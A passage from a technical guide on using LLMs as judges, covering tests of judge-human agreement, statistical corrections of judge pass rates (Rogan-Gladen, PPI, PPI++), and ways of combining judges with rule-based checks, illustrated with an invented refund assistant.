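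In an invented example, three staff members label 100 explanations, and the test first leaves out one of them, Ana. The judge matches the other two at least as well as Ana does on 85 explanations, and Ana matches them at least as well as the judge does on 90. Ties count for both, so the numbers add up to more than 100. The judge "wins" against Ana if its share is significantly above hers minus a margin that reflects the lower cost of a judge. The paper uses a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained labellers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. If Ana is an expert, the judge wins because its 0.85 is significantly above 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. The test repeats this comparison for each person and corrects for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

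Ana did better than the judge, which wins here only because of the margin. A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough for its price, though not necessarily as good as a person.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on SummEval or MT-Bench without examples in the prompt. They warn that a judge can pass because the people it is compared with were careless, and advise reporting how well the people agreed and using a margin below 0.1 when that agreement is low.

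When failures are rare, a judge that never rejects anything can also pass the test. Suppose only 5 of the 100 explanations are unacceptable and all three members of staff reject exactly those five. A judge that passes everything still does as well as each of them on the other 95. The five-point gap is well inside the margin of 0.2, so this judge would pass the test against all three. The paper offers a modified version for unbalanced labels, and a shop whose assistant rarely fails should use it or check specificity separately.

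The basic test also requires each person to label enough of the same items as the others, which many teams can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and at least three human labels for each, replaces one of the labels with the judge's, and compares alpha before and after. By default, the judge passes if the replacement demonstrably raises disagreement by less than 10%. If alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and must stay below 0.44, so alpha must stay above 0.56. Alpha corrects for chance, so the judge that passes everything would fail this test.

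About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first. They passed in 95 when each judge used the best of five prompts. Some of that increase may be luck if the same labels were used to choose the prompt and test the judge. The result depended mainly on the dataset, so passing on one task is little reason to skip the test on another.

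Both tests use human performance as the standard, which may be too low for a gate. If a typical staff member misses a third of the wrong payment times, a judge that also misses a third can pass either test.

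## Estimating the true pass rate from judge verdicts

Suppose the invented shop runs its refund assistant on 1,000 new requests. Nobody has labelled the explanations, but the judge passes 850 of them. A judge that makes mistakes will usually pass a different share than people would, so the true pass rate is probably not 85%. The judge's error rates, or a small set of human labels, can correct the estimate.

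### Why the raw pass rate is biased

A judge's passes include acceptable outputs that it was right to pass and unacceptable ones that it should have rejected:

judge's pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

judge's pass rate = J × true rate + (1 − specificity)

For the refund judge, J is 0.60 and 1 minus specificity is 0.35. It would pass 35% of the outputs if all of them were unacceptable and 95% if all were acceptable, so true rates from 0% to 100% are squeezed into the range from 35% to 95%. Low rates come out too high and high rates too low. The raw figure is right only where the false passes and false rejections cancel:

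true rate = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)) = 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875

The judge's raw pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 87.5% and too low when the true rate is above it. This is why true rates of 80% and 90% earlier came out as 83% and 89%. Running the judge on more outputs reduces random error but doesn't remove this bias.

The bias can be very large when the judge is poor and most outputs are wrong. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two small open models answered law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Gemma 3 12B got 33.4% right and Qwen 2.5 7B got 30.8%. Mistral Large, which judged their reasoning with the final answer removed, passed 72.3% and 69.8%. It overstated both pass rates by about 39 points. Because the two errors happened to be nearly equal, the measured gap between the models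 was 2.5 points, very close to the true gap of 2.6.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that when a judge matches the human label on 89% of outputs, the pass rate it gives can still be biased by up to 11 percentage points in either direction. The bias is largest when all the judge's mistakes are of one kind, either passing outputs that humans fail or failing outputs that humans pass.

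They also prove that a judge can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose the judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each model's answers with its own, and every model gets right all the questions the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra right answers as wrong, so the best model scores lowest. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU correctly, marked the ten best models on that benchmark. The resulting order was badly scrambled, though not reversed.

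### The Rogan-Gladen estimate

Solving the formula for the true rate removes the bias:

estimated true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

For the 1,000 new explanations, this gives (0.85 + 0.65 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.83. The formula is called the Rogan-Gladen estimate, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It requires J to be above 0, and chance can push the result below 0% or above 100%. If the refund judge had passed 97% of the explanations, the estimate would have been 103%, which Lee and colleagues would report as 100%.

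The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one, because the shop has only estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues give the variance as the sum of three terms divided by J². In the table, p is the judge's pass rate (0.85) and t is the corrected rate (0.83).

| Source of uncertainty | Term | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 judge verdicts | p(1 − p) / 1,000 | 0.000128 | 26% |
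| Specificity, from 40 unacceptable outputs | (1 − t)² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 40 | 0.000158 | 32% |
| Sensitivity, from 160 acceptable outputs | t² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 160 | 0.000206 | 42% |

The terms add up to 0.000492. Dividing by 0.60² gives 0.00137, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.037. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.76 to 0.91. The usual interval around the raw figure, 0.83 to 0.87, is much narrower but leaves out both the bias and the uncertainty about the judge.

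Sensitivity contributes the most, even though the shop knows it much more precisely than specificity, because an error in sensitivity affects the 83% of outputs that are acceptable, while an error in specificity affects only the other 17%.

For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate before calculating the interval. They also shift the interval's centre slightly. With the shop's numbers, the result is still 0.76 to 0.91. In their simulations, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The raw interval almost never did, except near the few true rates where the judge's errors cancel.

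Correction reduces bias but adds noise, so it doesn't always improve the estimate. Lee and colleagues used judges to rank six chatbots from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). Over 100 random splits of the data, they counted how often the full ranking matched the one from human votes.

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Right order, raw | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
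| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a correction based on few labels made the results worse. A correction based on four times as many labels improved them. The two GPT-4.1 rows use test sets of different sizes, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

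### What would narrow the interval

Labels of acceptable outputs improve the estimate of sensitivity, and labels of unacceptable ones improve the estimate of specificity. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between them:

unacceptable / acceptable ≈ (1 / p − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

For the refund judge, this is 0.176 × √7 = 0.47, so of 200 labels about 64 should be for unacceptable outputs and 136 for acceptable ones. The derivation assumes both error rates are small, and the judge's specificity of 0.65 means one of them is 0.35, but minimising the variance directly gives nearly the same split, 61 and 139. A team that has no error rates yet can start with about ten labels of each kind and use those to plan the rest.

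The shop has 40 and 160. The table shows what the rule and some other changes would do to the margin of error.

| Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| None | ±0.072 |
| Same number of labels, split 64 to 136 | ±0.071 |
| Same number of labels, split 100 to 100 | ±0.075 |
| 100 more labels, chosen to follow the rule | ±0.062 |
| 100 more labels, chosen at random | ±0.063 |
| 9,000 more judge verdicts, no new labels | ±0.063 |
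| 100 more random labels and 9,000 more verdicts | ±0.052 |
| A judge with a specificity of 0.80, same numbers of labels and verdicts | ±0.056 |

Labelling one more unacceptable output reduces the variance about three times as much as labelling one more acceptable output. If the shop could choose 100 outputs to label by type, it would want about 55 unacceptable ones, compared with the 20 it would get at random. But the gain over random labels is tiny, so random labels are the sensible choice here. The rule is more useful to a team that can already choose labelled outputs by type, for example from a large archive, and would otherwise have used equal numbers of each.

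Collecting more verdicts is the cheapest way to narrow the margin, but it soon stops helping. Even with unlimited verdicts, the margin would be ±0.062 because the judge's error rates would still be uncertain. Improving the judge narrows the margin more than adding 100 labels does, since every term is divided by J², but the revised judge would need new labels too.

### Prediction-powered inference

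The table leaves out an option that needs no new data. If the 200 labelled outputs are a random sample from the same version of the assistant, answering the same kinds of request, the shop can ignore the judge and use the human labels alone. People accepted 160 of the 200, which gives an estimated pass rate of 0.80 ± 0.055. This interval is narrower than the corrected one, which uses the same labels plus 1,000 judge verdicts.

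Lee and colleagues show that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854 before the Rogan-Gladen estimate can beat the labels alone, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences. The refund judge isn't good enough at any true pass rate.

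*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same data. It measures how much the judge's pass rate differs from the human one on the labelled outputs, then subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the new ones:

estimated true rate = 0.85 − (0.83 − 0.80) = 0.82

The variance again has one part for the new verdicts and one for the labels:

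variance = p(1 − p) / n + (variance of verdict minus label) / m

Here n is the number of new outputs and m the number of labelled ones. Verdict minus label is 1 for each of the 14 false passes, −1 for each of the 8 false rejections and 0 for the other 178 outputs, so its variance is 0.109. The total variance is 0.1275 / 1,000 + 0.109 / 200 = 0.00067, and the margin is ±0.051. The formula doesn't divide by J, so a weak judge doesn't inflate the interval the way it does with Rogan-Gladen.

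A weak judge can still make PPI less precise than the labels alone, because subtracting its errors adds noise. A later version, PPI++, reduces the judge's influence to whatever its verdicts are worth:

estimated true rate = human rate on labelled outputs + multiplier × (judge's pass rate on new outputs − judge's pass rate on labelled outputs)

The best multiplier is the covariance of verdict and label divided by the variance of the verdict, times n / (n + m). For the refund judge, this is (0.096 / 0.141) × (1,000 / 1,200) = 0.57. The estimate is then 0.80 + 0.57 × 0.02 = 0.81, with a margin of ±0.045. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the labels, the multiplier would be 0 and PPI++ would return the human rate.

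In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods mathematically, assuming that the labelled outputs are a random sample of all the outputs. They proved that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for every imperfect judge with J above 0. For pass-or-reject verdicts, PPI++ with the best multiplier is as precise as any standard method can be in large samples. When they simulated a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

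They also tried the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, using a random 10% of the votes as labels. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Rogan-Gladen gave 90% intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which are practically useless for a number between 0 and 1. The intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide with PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++.

PPI++ clearly did better than the other corrections here, but with judges this weak, a team would have lost nothing by using only the human votes. The standard formula gives an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set alone.

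### When the labels come from an older version

The case for PPI assumes that a team has human labels for outputs from the version it is evaluating. Teams often have labels only for a previous version's outputs.

The methods make different assumptions about what stays the same between the labelled outputs and the new ones. PPI assumes that the average difference between verdict and label is the same. But that difference depends on the true pass rate, which is why the refund judge went from 3 points too high to 1 point too low. Rogan-Gladen assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same, so the share of acceptable outputs can change. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason, although it is less precise. When they simulated new outputs with a true pass rate of 50% and labelled outputs with rates from 25% to 75%, PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed,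 but Rogan-Gladen was not.

All the methods can be written in the form used for PPI++, with different multipliers. As Fiedler shows, the multiplier that lets old labels be used to estimate a new pass rate is 1 / J, and using it turns PPI++ into Rogan-Gladen. For the refund judge, this gives 0.80 + 0.02 / 0.60 = 0.83, the same as before. The last column of this table shows a hypothetical case in which a new version's true pass rate has risen to 0.90, so the judge passes 89%, but the labels still come from the old version.

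| Method | Multiplier | Estimate, labels from the same version | Estimate, true rate now 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.800 ± 0.055 | 0.80 |
| PPI++ | 0.57 | 0.811 ± 0.045 | 0.83 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.820 ± 0.051 | 0.86 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 0.833 ± 0.072 | 0.90 |

PPI++ gives the most precise estimate when the human labels come from the version being evaluated. With labels from an older version, its estimate shows only three of the new version's ten points of improvement, because it gives too much weight to the pass rate in the old human labels. The Rogan-Gladen estimate shows all ten, provided that the judge's error rates are the same on both versions.

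### Error rates borrowed from another model

That last condition is easy to violate. Judges respond to length, style and confident wording, and a new model usually changes all of these. If a team estimates the error rates on model B and uses them to correct the pass rate of model A, Fiedler's formula gives the resulting bias:

bias = (A's true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − A's true rate) × change in specificity) / J on model B

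Each change is the judge's rate on A minus its rate on B. Suppose the shop's new version writes more smoothly, and the judge's specificity on it falls from 0.65 to 0.55. If the true pass rate is 0.83, the corrected figure will be about 3 points too high (0.17 × 0.10 / 0.60). If sensitivity falls by 0.10 instead, the figure will be about 14 points too low. When most outputs are acceptable, a judge that becomes stricter towards good outputs therefore causes a much larger error than one that becomes equally more lenient towards bad ones.

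If the same judge error rates apply to both models in a comparison, the corrected difference in their pass rates is the raw difference divided by J. Because J is positive, the correction can't change which model leads. If the judge's raw verdicts favour the wrong model, the correction makes that model's lead look larger.

Fiedler simulated this with a true difference of 5 points between two models. In one series, J was 0.3 on the first model and between 0.3 and 0.6 on the second. The bias of the shared correction grew steadily with the gap in J. At the largest gap, the corrected difference was further from the true difference than the raw one was, and its interval contained the true difference less often. PPI++, with labels for each model, stayed fairly stable. In a second series, with the gap in J fixed at 0.05, the shared correction's intervals still missed the true difference too often,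 even when the judge was moderately good.

The biology questions in MMLU-Pro provide a real example. Fiedler set aside a third of the 717 questions for calibration. Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma 3. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed the answers. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. The table shows the estimates of Gemma 3's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

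| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

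The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead. With Mistral Large as the judge, correcting them with error rates measured on another model's answers more than doubled the mistake. Mistral Large's sensitivity was 0.99 on Qwen's answers but only 0.75 on Gemma 3's, so it rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers. When its verdicts were corrected with Qwen's rates, Gemma 3's accuracy was estimated at 24.4% instead of 76.6%. Correcting with each model's own error rates no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but the intervals were too wide to be useful.

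PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. Even with twice as many labels, it estimated leads of 14.2 and 13.3 points with the two judges, and neither interval contained the true 4.8. Fiedler takes this as a sign that no method is safe when J is so low, but the published error rates suggest that an unrepresentative calibration set was the cause. They imply that Gemma 3 answered 193 of the 239 calibration questions correctly and Qwen 163, a lead of 12.6 points, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. With a weak judge, PPI++ relies mainly on the human labels, and these came from questions on which Gemma 3 did unusually well. Both judges used the same set, so their similar errors are not independent.

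The setup may also exaggerate how differently the judges treated the two models. The judges were instructed to check whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the true label recorded only whether the final answer was right. If a model often reached the right answer with insufficient reasoning, a judge's measured sensitivity on that model would be low even if the judge followed its instructions exactly. The warning about borrowed error rates still holds, because real rubrics and labels often differ in similar ways.

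Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, together with the difference and its interval. A difference clearly away from zero rules out shared error rates, as in biology, but an interval that includes zero doesn't establish that the error rates are shared. On the mathematics questions, Gemma 3's true lead was only 0.3 points, and the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. PPI++ put it behind by less than one point, with intervals that included the true value.

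The shop therefore needs to label some outputs from every version it wants to compare. It can use old error rates to get a first impression of a new version, but it can only check whether those rates still apply by collecting new labels. Once it has enough new labels, it can use PPI++.

### How many labels a judge can save

If every version needs its own labels, the judge's value lies in how far it stretches them. Dorner and colleagues derive an upper limit on this for pass-or-reject verdicts. However many outputs the judge scores, one human label can be worth at most

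1 / (1 − r²)

labels used alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The limit holds for every unbiased method that uses randomly chosen labels, and PPI++ reaches it as the number of verdicts grows. For the refund judge, r² is 0.41 and the limit is 1.69, so its 200 labels can do the work of at most 338. With 1,000 verdicts they do the work of about 300.

Their main result is that r² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Each label used with the judge is then worth at most two labels without it, so the judge saves at most half of the labelling. This matters most for the newest models, which are likely to be better than any available judge. If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit on what a label is worth rises in proportion. With half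 as many mistakes, each label is worth at most four.

These are upper limits, and real savings are usually smaller. On MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the limit calculated from the actual correlations stayed below two in nearly every case, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model. The exceptions were strong judges scoring Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little, but not enough to exceed two for the strongest model. All these models are now old, and newer judges may correlate better with human labels. But newer models are also harder to judge, and the same formula applies to newer judges and models.

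How often a judge agrees with people is a poor guide to how much it reduces the number of human labels needed. Suppose 95% of the assistant's outputs are acceptable and a judge passes a random 95% of them. The judge agrees with people on about 90% of the outputs, and its pass rate is unbiased. But the correlation r between its verdicts and the human labels is 0, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

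The refund judge currently agrees with people more often (89%) than the assistant is right (80%), so the limit of two doesn't strictly apply to it. If the assistant's true pass rate rose to 95%, the limit would apply, because the same judge would agree with people only 93.5% of the time. The most that a label could be worth would fall from 1.69 to 1.30. A judge that helps early in development may therefore contribute very little close to release.

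The gain from the judge can sometimes exceed the limit of two. Sampling labels separately from easy and hard groups of outputs can help somewhat, although Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely took the gain past two for the best models. The gain can be larger when a task is easier to check than to do, as the shop's task is for a judge with the order and the policy in its prompt. If a better rubric raised the judge's sensitivity to 0.98 and its specificity to 0.95, each human label could be worth up to three labels used without the judge, at a true pass rate of 95%.

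## Combining the three kinds of scorer

The refund judge passes 14 of the 40 unacceptable outputs in the invented calibration set, and another scorer might catch some of them. Suppose the shop adds a deterministic check that compares the refund with the listed price. It rejects 18 of the 40 unacceptable outputs, but also 4 of the 160 acceptable ones, because it ignores the discount codes those customers used.

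How much the check helps depends on whether it rejects the outputs that the judge misses. In this example, judge and check both reject 14 of the unacceptable outputs, and the judge passes all 4 of the acceptable outputs that the check rejects:

| Verdicts | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 148 | 10 | 94% |
| Judge passes, check rejects | 4 | 4 | 50% |
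| Judge rejects, check passes | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Both reject | 0 | 14 | 0% |

A combination rule decides which of these rows pass.

### All must pass, or any may pass

In its January 2026 guide to evaluating agents, Anthropic lists three ways to combine scorers on a task. A team can require the output to pass every scorer, require the weighted total of the scores to reach a threshold, or mix the two.

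If all must pass, only the first row gets through. False passes fall from 14 to 10, and the unacceptable share of passed outputs falls from 8.4% to 6.3% (10 / 158). If the two scorers made independent errors, their false-pass rates would multiply, and fewer would remain:

40 × 0.35 × 0.55 = 7.7

The result depends on which outputs the check rejects, as well as how many. If it had rejected all 14 of the judge's false passes, none would remain, but if it had rejected only outputs that the judge also rejects, all 14 would remain.

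False passes fall from 14 to 10 and false rejections rise from 8 to 12, so the total number of mistakes stays at 22. This trade is worthwhile only if a wrong refund is worse for the shop than a needless block. The trade gets worse as the shop adds checks. Ten checks that each independently reject 1% of acceptable outputs together reject almost 10% of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

If any scorer may pass an output, only the last row fails:

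| Rule | False passes | False rejections | Unacceptable share of passes | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 14 | 8 | 8.4% | 0.60 |
| Check alone | 22 | 4 | 12.4% | 0.43 |
| Both must pass | 10 | 12 | 6.3% | 0.68 |
| Either may pass | 26 | 0 | 14.0% | 0.35 |

Passing an output when either scorer passes it is a bad rule here, because a good output must have the right amount, but an output with the right amount can still be bad. In mathematics, by contrast, a strict rule that compares answers with a reference rarely passes a wrong answer but rejects many right ones. Huang and colleagues therefore accepted every answer that their rule-based checker passed and used a model to check only those it rejected. Recall rose by about 3 points over the rule alone, and precision stayed above 98%. The combination could also beat the model alone, because small models sometimes go wrong by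 reasoning too much about easy cases that the rule judges correctly.

The choice between the two rules depends on what a pass means. A scorer that tests a necessary condition should be able to reject an output on its own, and a scorer whose pass nearly proves the output is good should be able to accept it on its own.

### How a weighted sum passes a wrong refund

A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Suppose the shop gives the amount check a weight of 0.3, similarity to a model answer 0.2 and the judge's score for writing quality 0.5, and passes any output with a total of at least 0.6. Here are two invented outputs about the $40 kettle:

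| Output | Amount check | Similarity | Judge's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent explanation, refund of $60 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Curt explanation, refund of $40 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The wrong refund passes and the right one fails.

Changing the weights can fix this. If the amount check's weight is greater than 1 minus the threshold (0.4 here), an output with the wrong amount can't pass. But every condition that must hold needs a weight that large, and the weights can't add up to more than 1, so five such conditions require a threshold above 0.8. It is simpler to make those conditions mandatory and use the weighted sum only for the rest, which is one way to build Anthropic's hybrid.

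Weighted scores are still useful during development. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, since a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. A team that records only "fail" for both can't see the improvement from one to the other. The team can still use a different score to decide whether to release.

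### Keeping a graded score inside bands

A hybrid can also keep the graded score of outputs that fail a mandatory check. HERO, a method for training models in mathematics, does this by letting a rule choose a band of scores and a model choose the place within it. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combine a rule-based answer checker with a reward model, a model trained to give answers a numerical score. For each question, HERO splits the sampled answers into those the rule accepts and those it rejects, then rescales the reward model's scores within each group:

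- rejected by the rule: −α + 2α × position in the group
- accepted by the rule: 1 − β + 2β × position in the group

The position runs from 0 for the lowest reward-model score in the group to 1 for the highest. When α and β are both 0.05, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Any accepted answer therefore scores higher than any rejected one, regardless of their reward-model scores.

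The rule was the better choice for setting the bands because it almost never accepted a wrong answer. On 750 answers that are hard to check, one version of the rule accepted 68.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The reward model, at its most lenient threshold, accepted 91.7% of the right answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

Tao and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with different rewards. The first column shows average accuracy on four test sets with answers that are easy to check. The second appears to be for HardVerify-Math, which has 250 problems with answers that are harder to check.

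| Reward used in training | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Rule only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Best of three weighted sums | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Bands only | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Full HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted sums barely improved on the rule. Full HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely, so the "bands only" row is the fairer comparison with the weighted sums. The gain on the harder set is large, but a score on 250 problems has a margin of error of about 6 points.

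Scaling may explain part of the difference. If the reward model's scores ran from 0 to 1, a sum with a weight of 0.9 on the rule would keep accepted and rejected answers apart as well as HERO does. But in one training run, the average raw score rose from below 5 to over 30. With scores that large, the reward model's score can outweigh the rule even at a weight of 0.1. A team that adds up scores should check the scores' ranges as well as their weights.

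HERO is a training method, so these results don't measure its error rates as a gate. It also can't correct a rule that rejects a right answer, because that answer can score at most 0.05. The shop can still use HERO's ordering to compare two versions of the assistant. The judge's score for writing would then rank the outputs with the right amount, but couldn't lift an output with the wrong amount above them.

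### Cheap scorers first

Running scorers in sequence saves money. If the shop runs the amount check first and sends only the outputs that pass to the judge, the judge scores 178 outputs instead of 200, which is 11% fewer calls. The final verdicts are the same as if the shop ran both scorers on every output and required both to pass.

The saving is larger when the first scorer can both pass and reject, and hands over only the cases in between. *JEV-as-a-Judge*, by Li and colleagues, uses a decision model in this way and hands a case to a stronger LLM judge when the model's highest probability is too low. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a threshold of 0.9 sent 34% of cases to GPT-6 and kept 99% of its accuracy at 57% of its fee. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a saving of 70–80% for the same work, with less than 2% of accuracy lost. The two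 accounts may describe different settings, so a team should measure the cost on its own cases:

cost = cost of first scorer + share passed on × cost of second scorer on those cases

The last term is easy to underestimate. Decision models are cheap, so if all cases cost the same, passing 34% of them to the strong judge should cost little more than 34% of the full fee. The figure is 57%, so the uncertain cases probably cost more than average, perhaps because the strong judge reasons longer about them.

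The errors of such a sequence come from two places:

errors = first scorer's errors on the cases it settles + second scorer's errors on the rest

However good the second judge is, it can't correct a confident mistake by the first scorer. If the shop let a cosine above 0.9 settle a case, the kettle explanation with the 14-day deadline would pass at 0.93 without reaching the judge. A weak first scorer that is rarely confident saves little or nothing, because most cases still go to the judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* reports that a model near chance on the task sends on 90% to 100% of cases.

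Good confidence estimates aren't enough either. The second judge has to be right on the cases where the first is wrong, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that decision models and LLM judges tend to be wrong on the same cases. When that happens, passing a case to the second judge costs more and mostly repeats the first one's mistake.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Anthropic compares evaluation methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one layer stops what slips through the holes in another. Combining methods helps only to the extent that they miss different errors, and LLM judges often miss the same ones.

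Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families label 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI. A judge's label counted as an error if it differed from the majority label of 100 people. The average correlation (φ) between two judges' errors was 0.391.

This correlation reduces what an extra vote is worth. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance by k, but correlated errors multiply the result by 1 + (k − 1)φ. The panel is therefore as precise as a smaller number of independent votes:

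effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Five judges would give 1.95 effective votes, and no number of judges with this correlation could exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On SNLI, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. Picking the best judge requires human labels, which any serious use of a judge needs anyway.

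Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those people disagreed on most, where the majority label isn't the only reasonable one. This can't explain all of the shared errors, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. The tasks were all classification or a choice between two answers, so judges that score long outputs against a rubric might share more or fewer errors.

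Using judges from different companies helped surprisingly little. Two judges from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than two from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.456. Methods that weight judges by their accuracy or estimate their error rates closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved. A more elaborate method that used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

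The same reasoning applies to the shop's two scorers. If f₁ and f₂ are their false-pass rates, the share of unacceptable outputs that both pass is:

f₁ × f₂ + φ × √(f₁ × (1 − f₁) × f₂ × (1 − f₂))

For the judge and the amount check, φ on the unacceptable outputs is 0.24, which gives the 10 false passes in the table rather than the 7.7 expected if their errors were independent. If the shop had instead added a second LLM judge that also rejected 18 of the 40, with errors correlated at Kohli's 0.391, about 11.4 false passes would remain. The difference is only one or two outputs, but the check is also much cheaper than a second judge.

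### Combinations fitted to human labels

A team can use human labels to decide how to combine the scores, instead of choosing a rule itself. Cao and colleagues did this within a single judge by fitting weights to its attribute readings, and the same idea works across judges.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, gave ten LLM judges a rubric each, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. They then trained two models to predict an overall preference score from the ten results. The measure is R², the share of the variation in the preference scores that a method explains:

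| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Best linear rescaling | 0.544 |
| Additive model, one curve per judge | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

More than half of the improvement over the plain mean came from a linear rescaling that doesn't fit a separate weight for each of the ten judges. Unlike in Kohli's panel, the ten judges together explained far more than the best one alone. This is probably because they answered different questions, while Kohli's judges all answered the same one.

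However, the preference scores came from a language model rather than from people. The model played 14 personas, from a child to a professor, and each answer got the score of one persona picked at random. Such scores may be easier to predict with LLM judges than human scores are. Picking personas at random also added noise. When the target was the average of all 14 personas' scores, the additive model's R² rose to 0.695 with the same judges.

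Harmlessness was among the criteria that contributed least to the predictions. Sprejer and colleagues call this concerning for safety-critical uses, and the problem is general. A fit gives weight to criteria that explain many of the differences between labels, so a rare failure gets little weight even if it is serious. If wrong refunds are rare in the shop's labels, a fitted combination could treat them as the weighted sum did. Mandatory conditions should therefore stay outside the fit.

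A fit also needs more labels as the number of scorers grows. The table of verdicts at the start of this section is the most flexible fit, because it estimates a separate share of acceptable outputs for every combination of verdicts. Its second row contains only 8 outputs, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 78%. Each additional pass-or-reject scorer doubles the number of rows. Seven scorers would produce 128 rows, and the shop's labels would average fewer than two per row.

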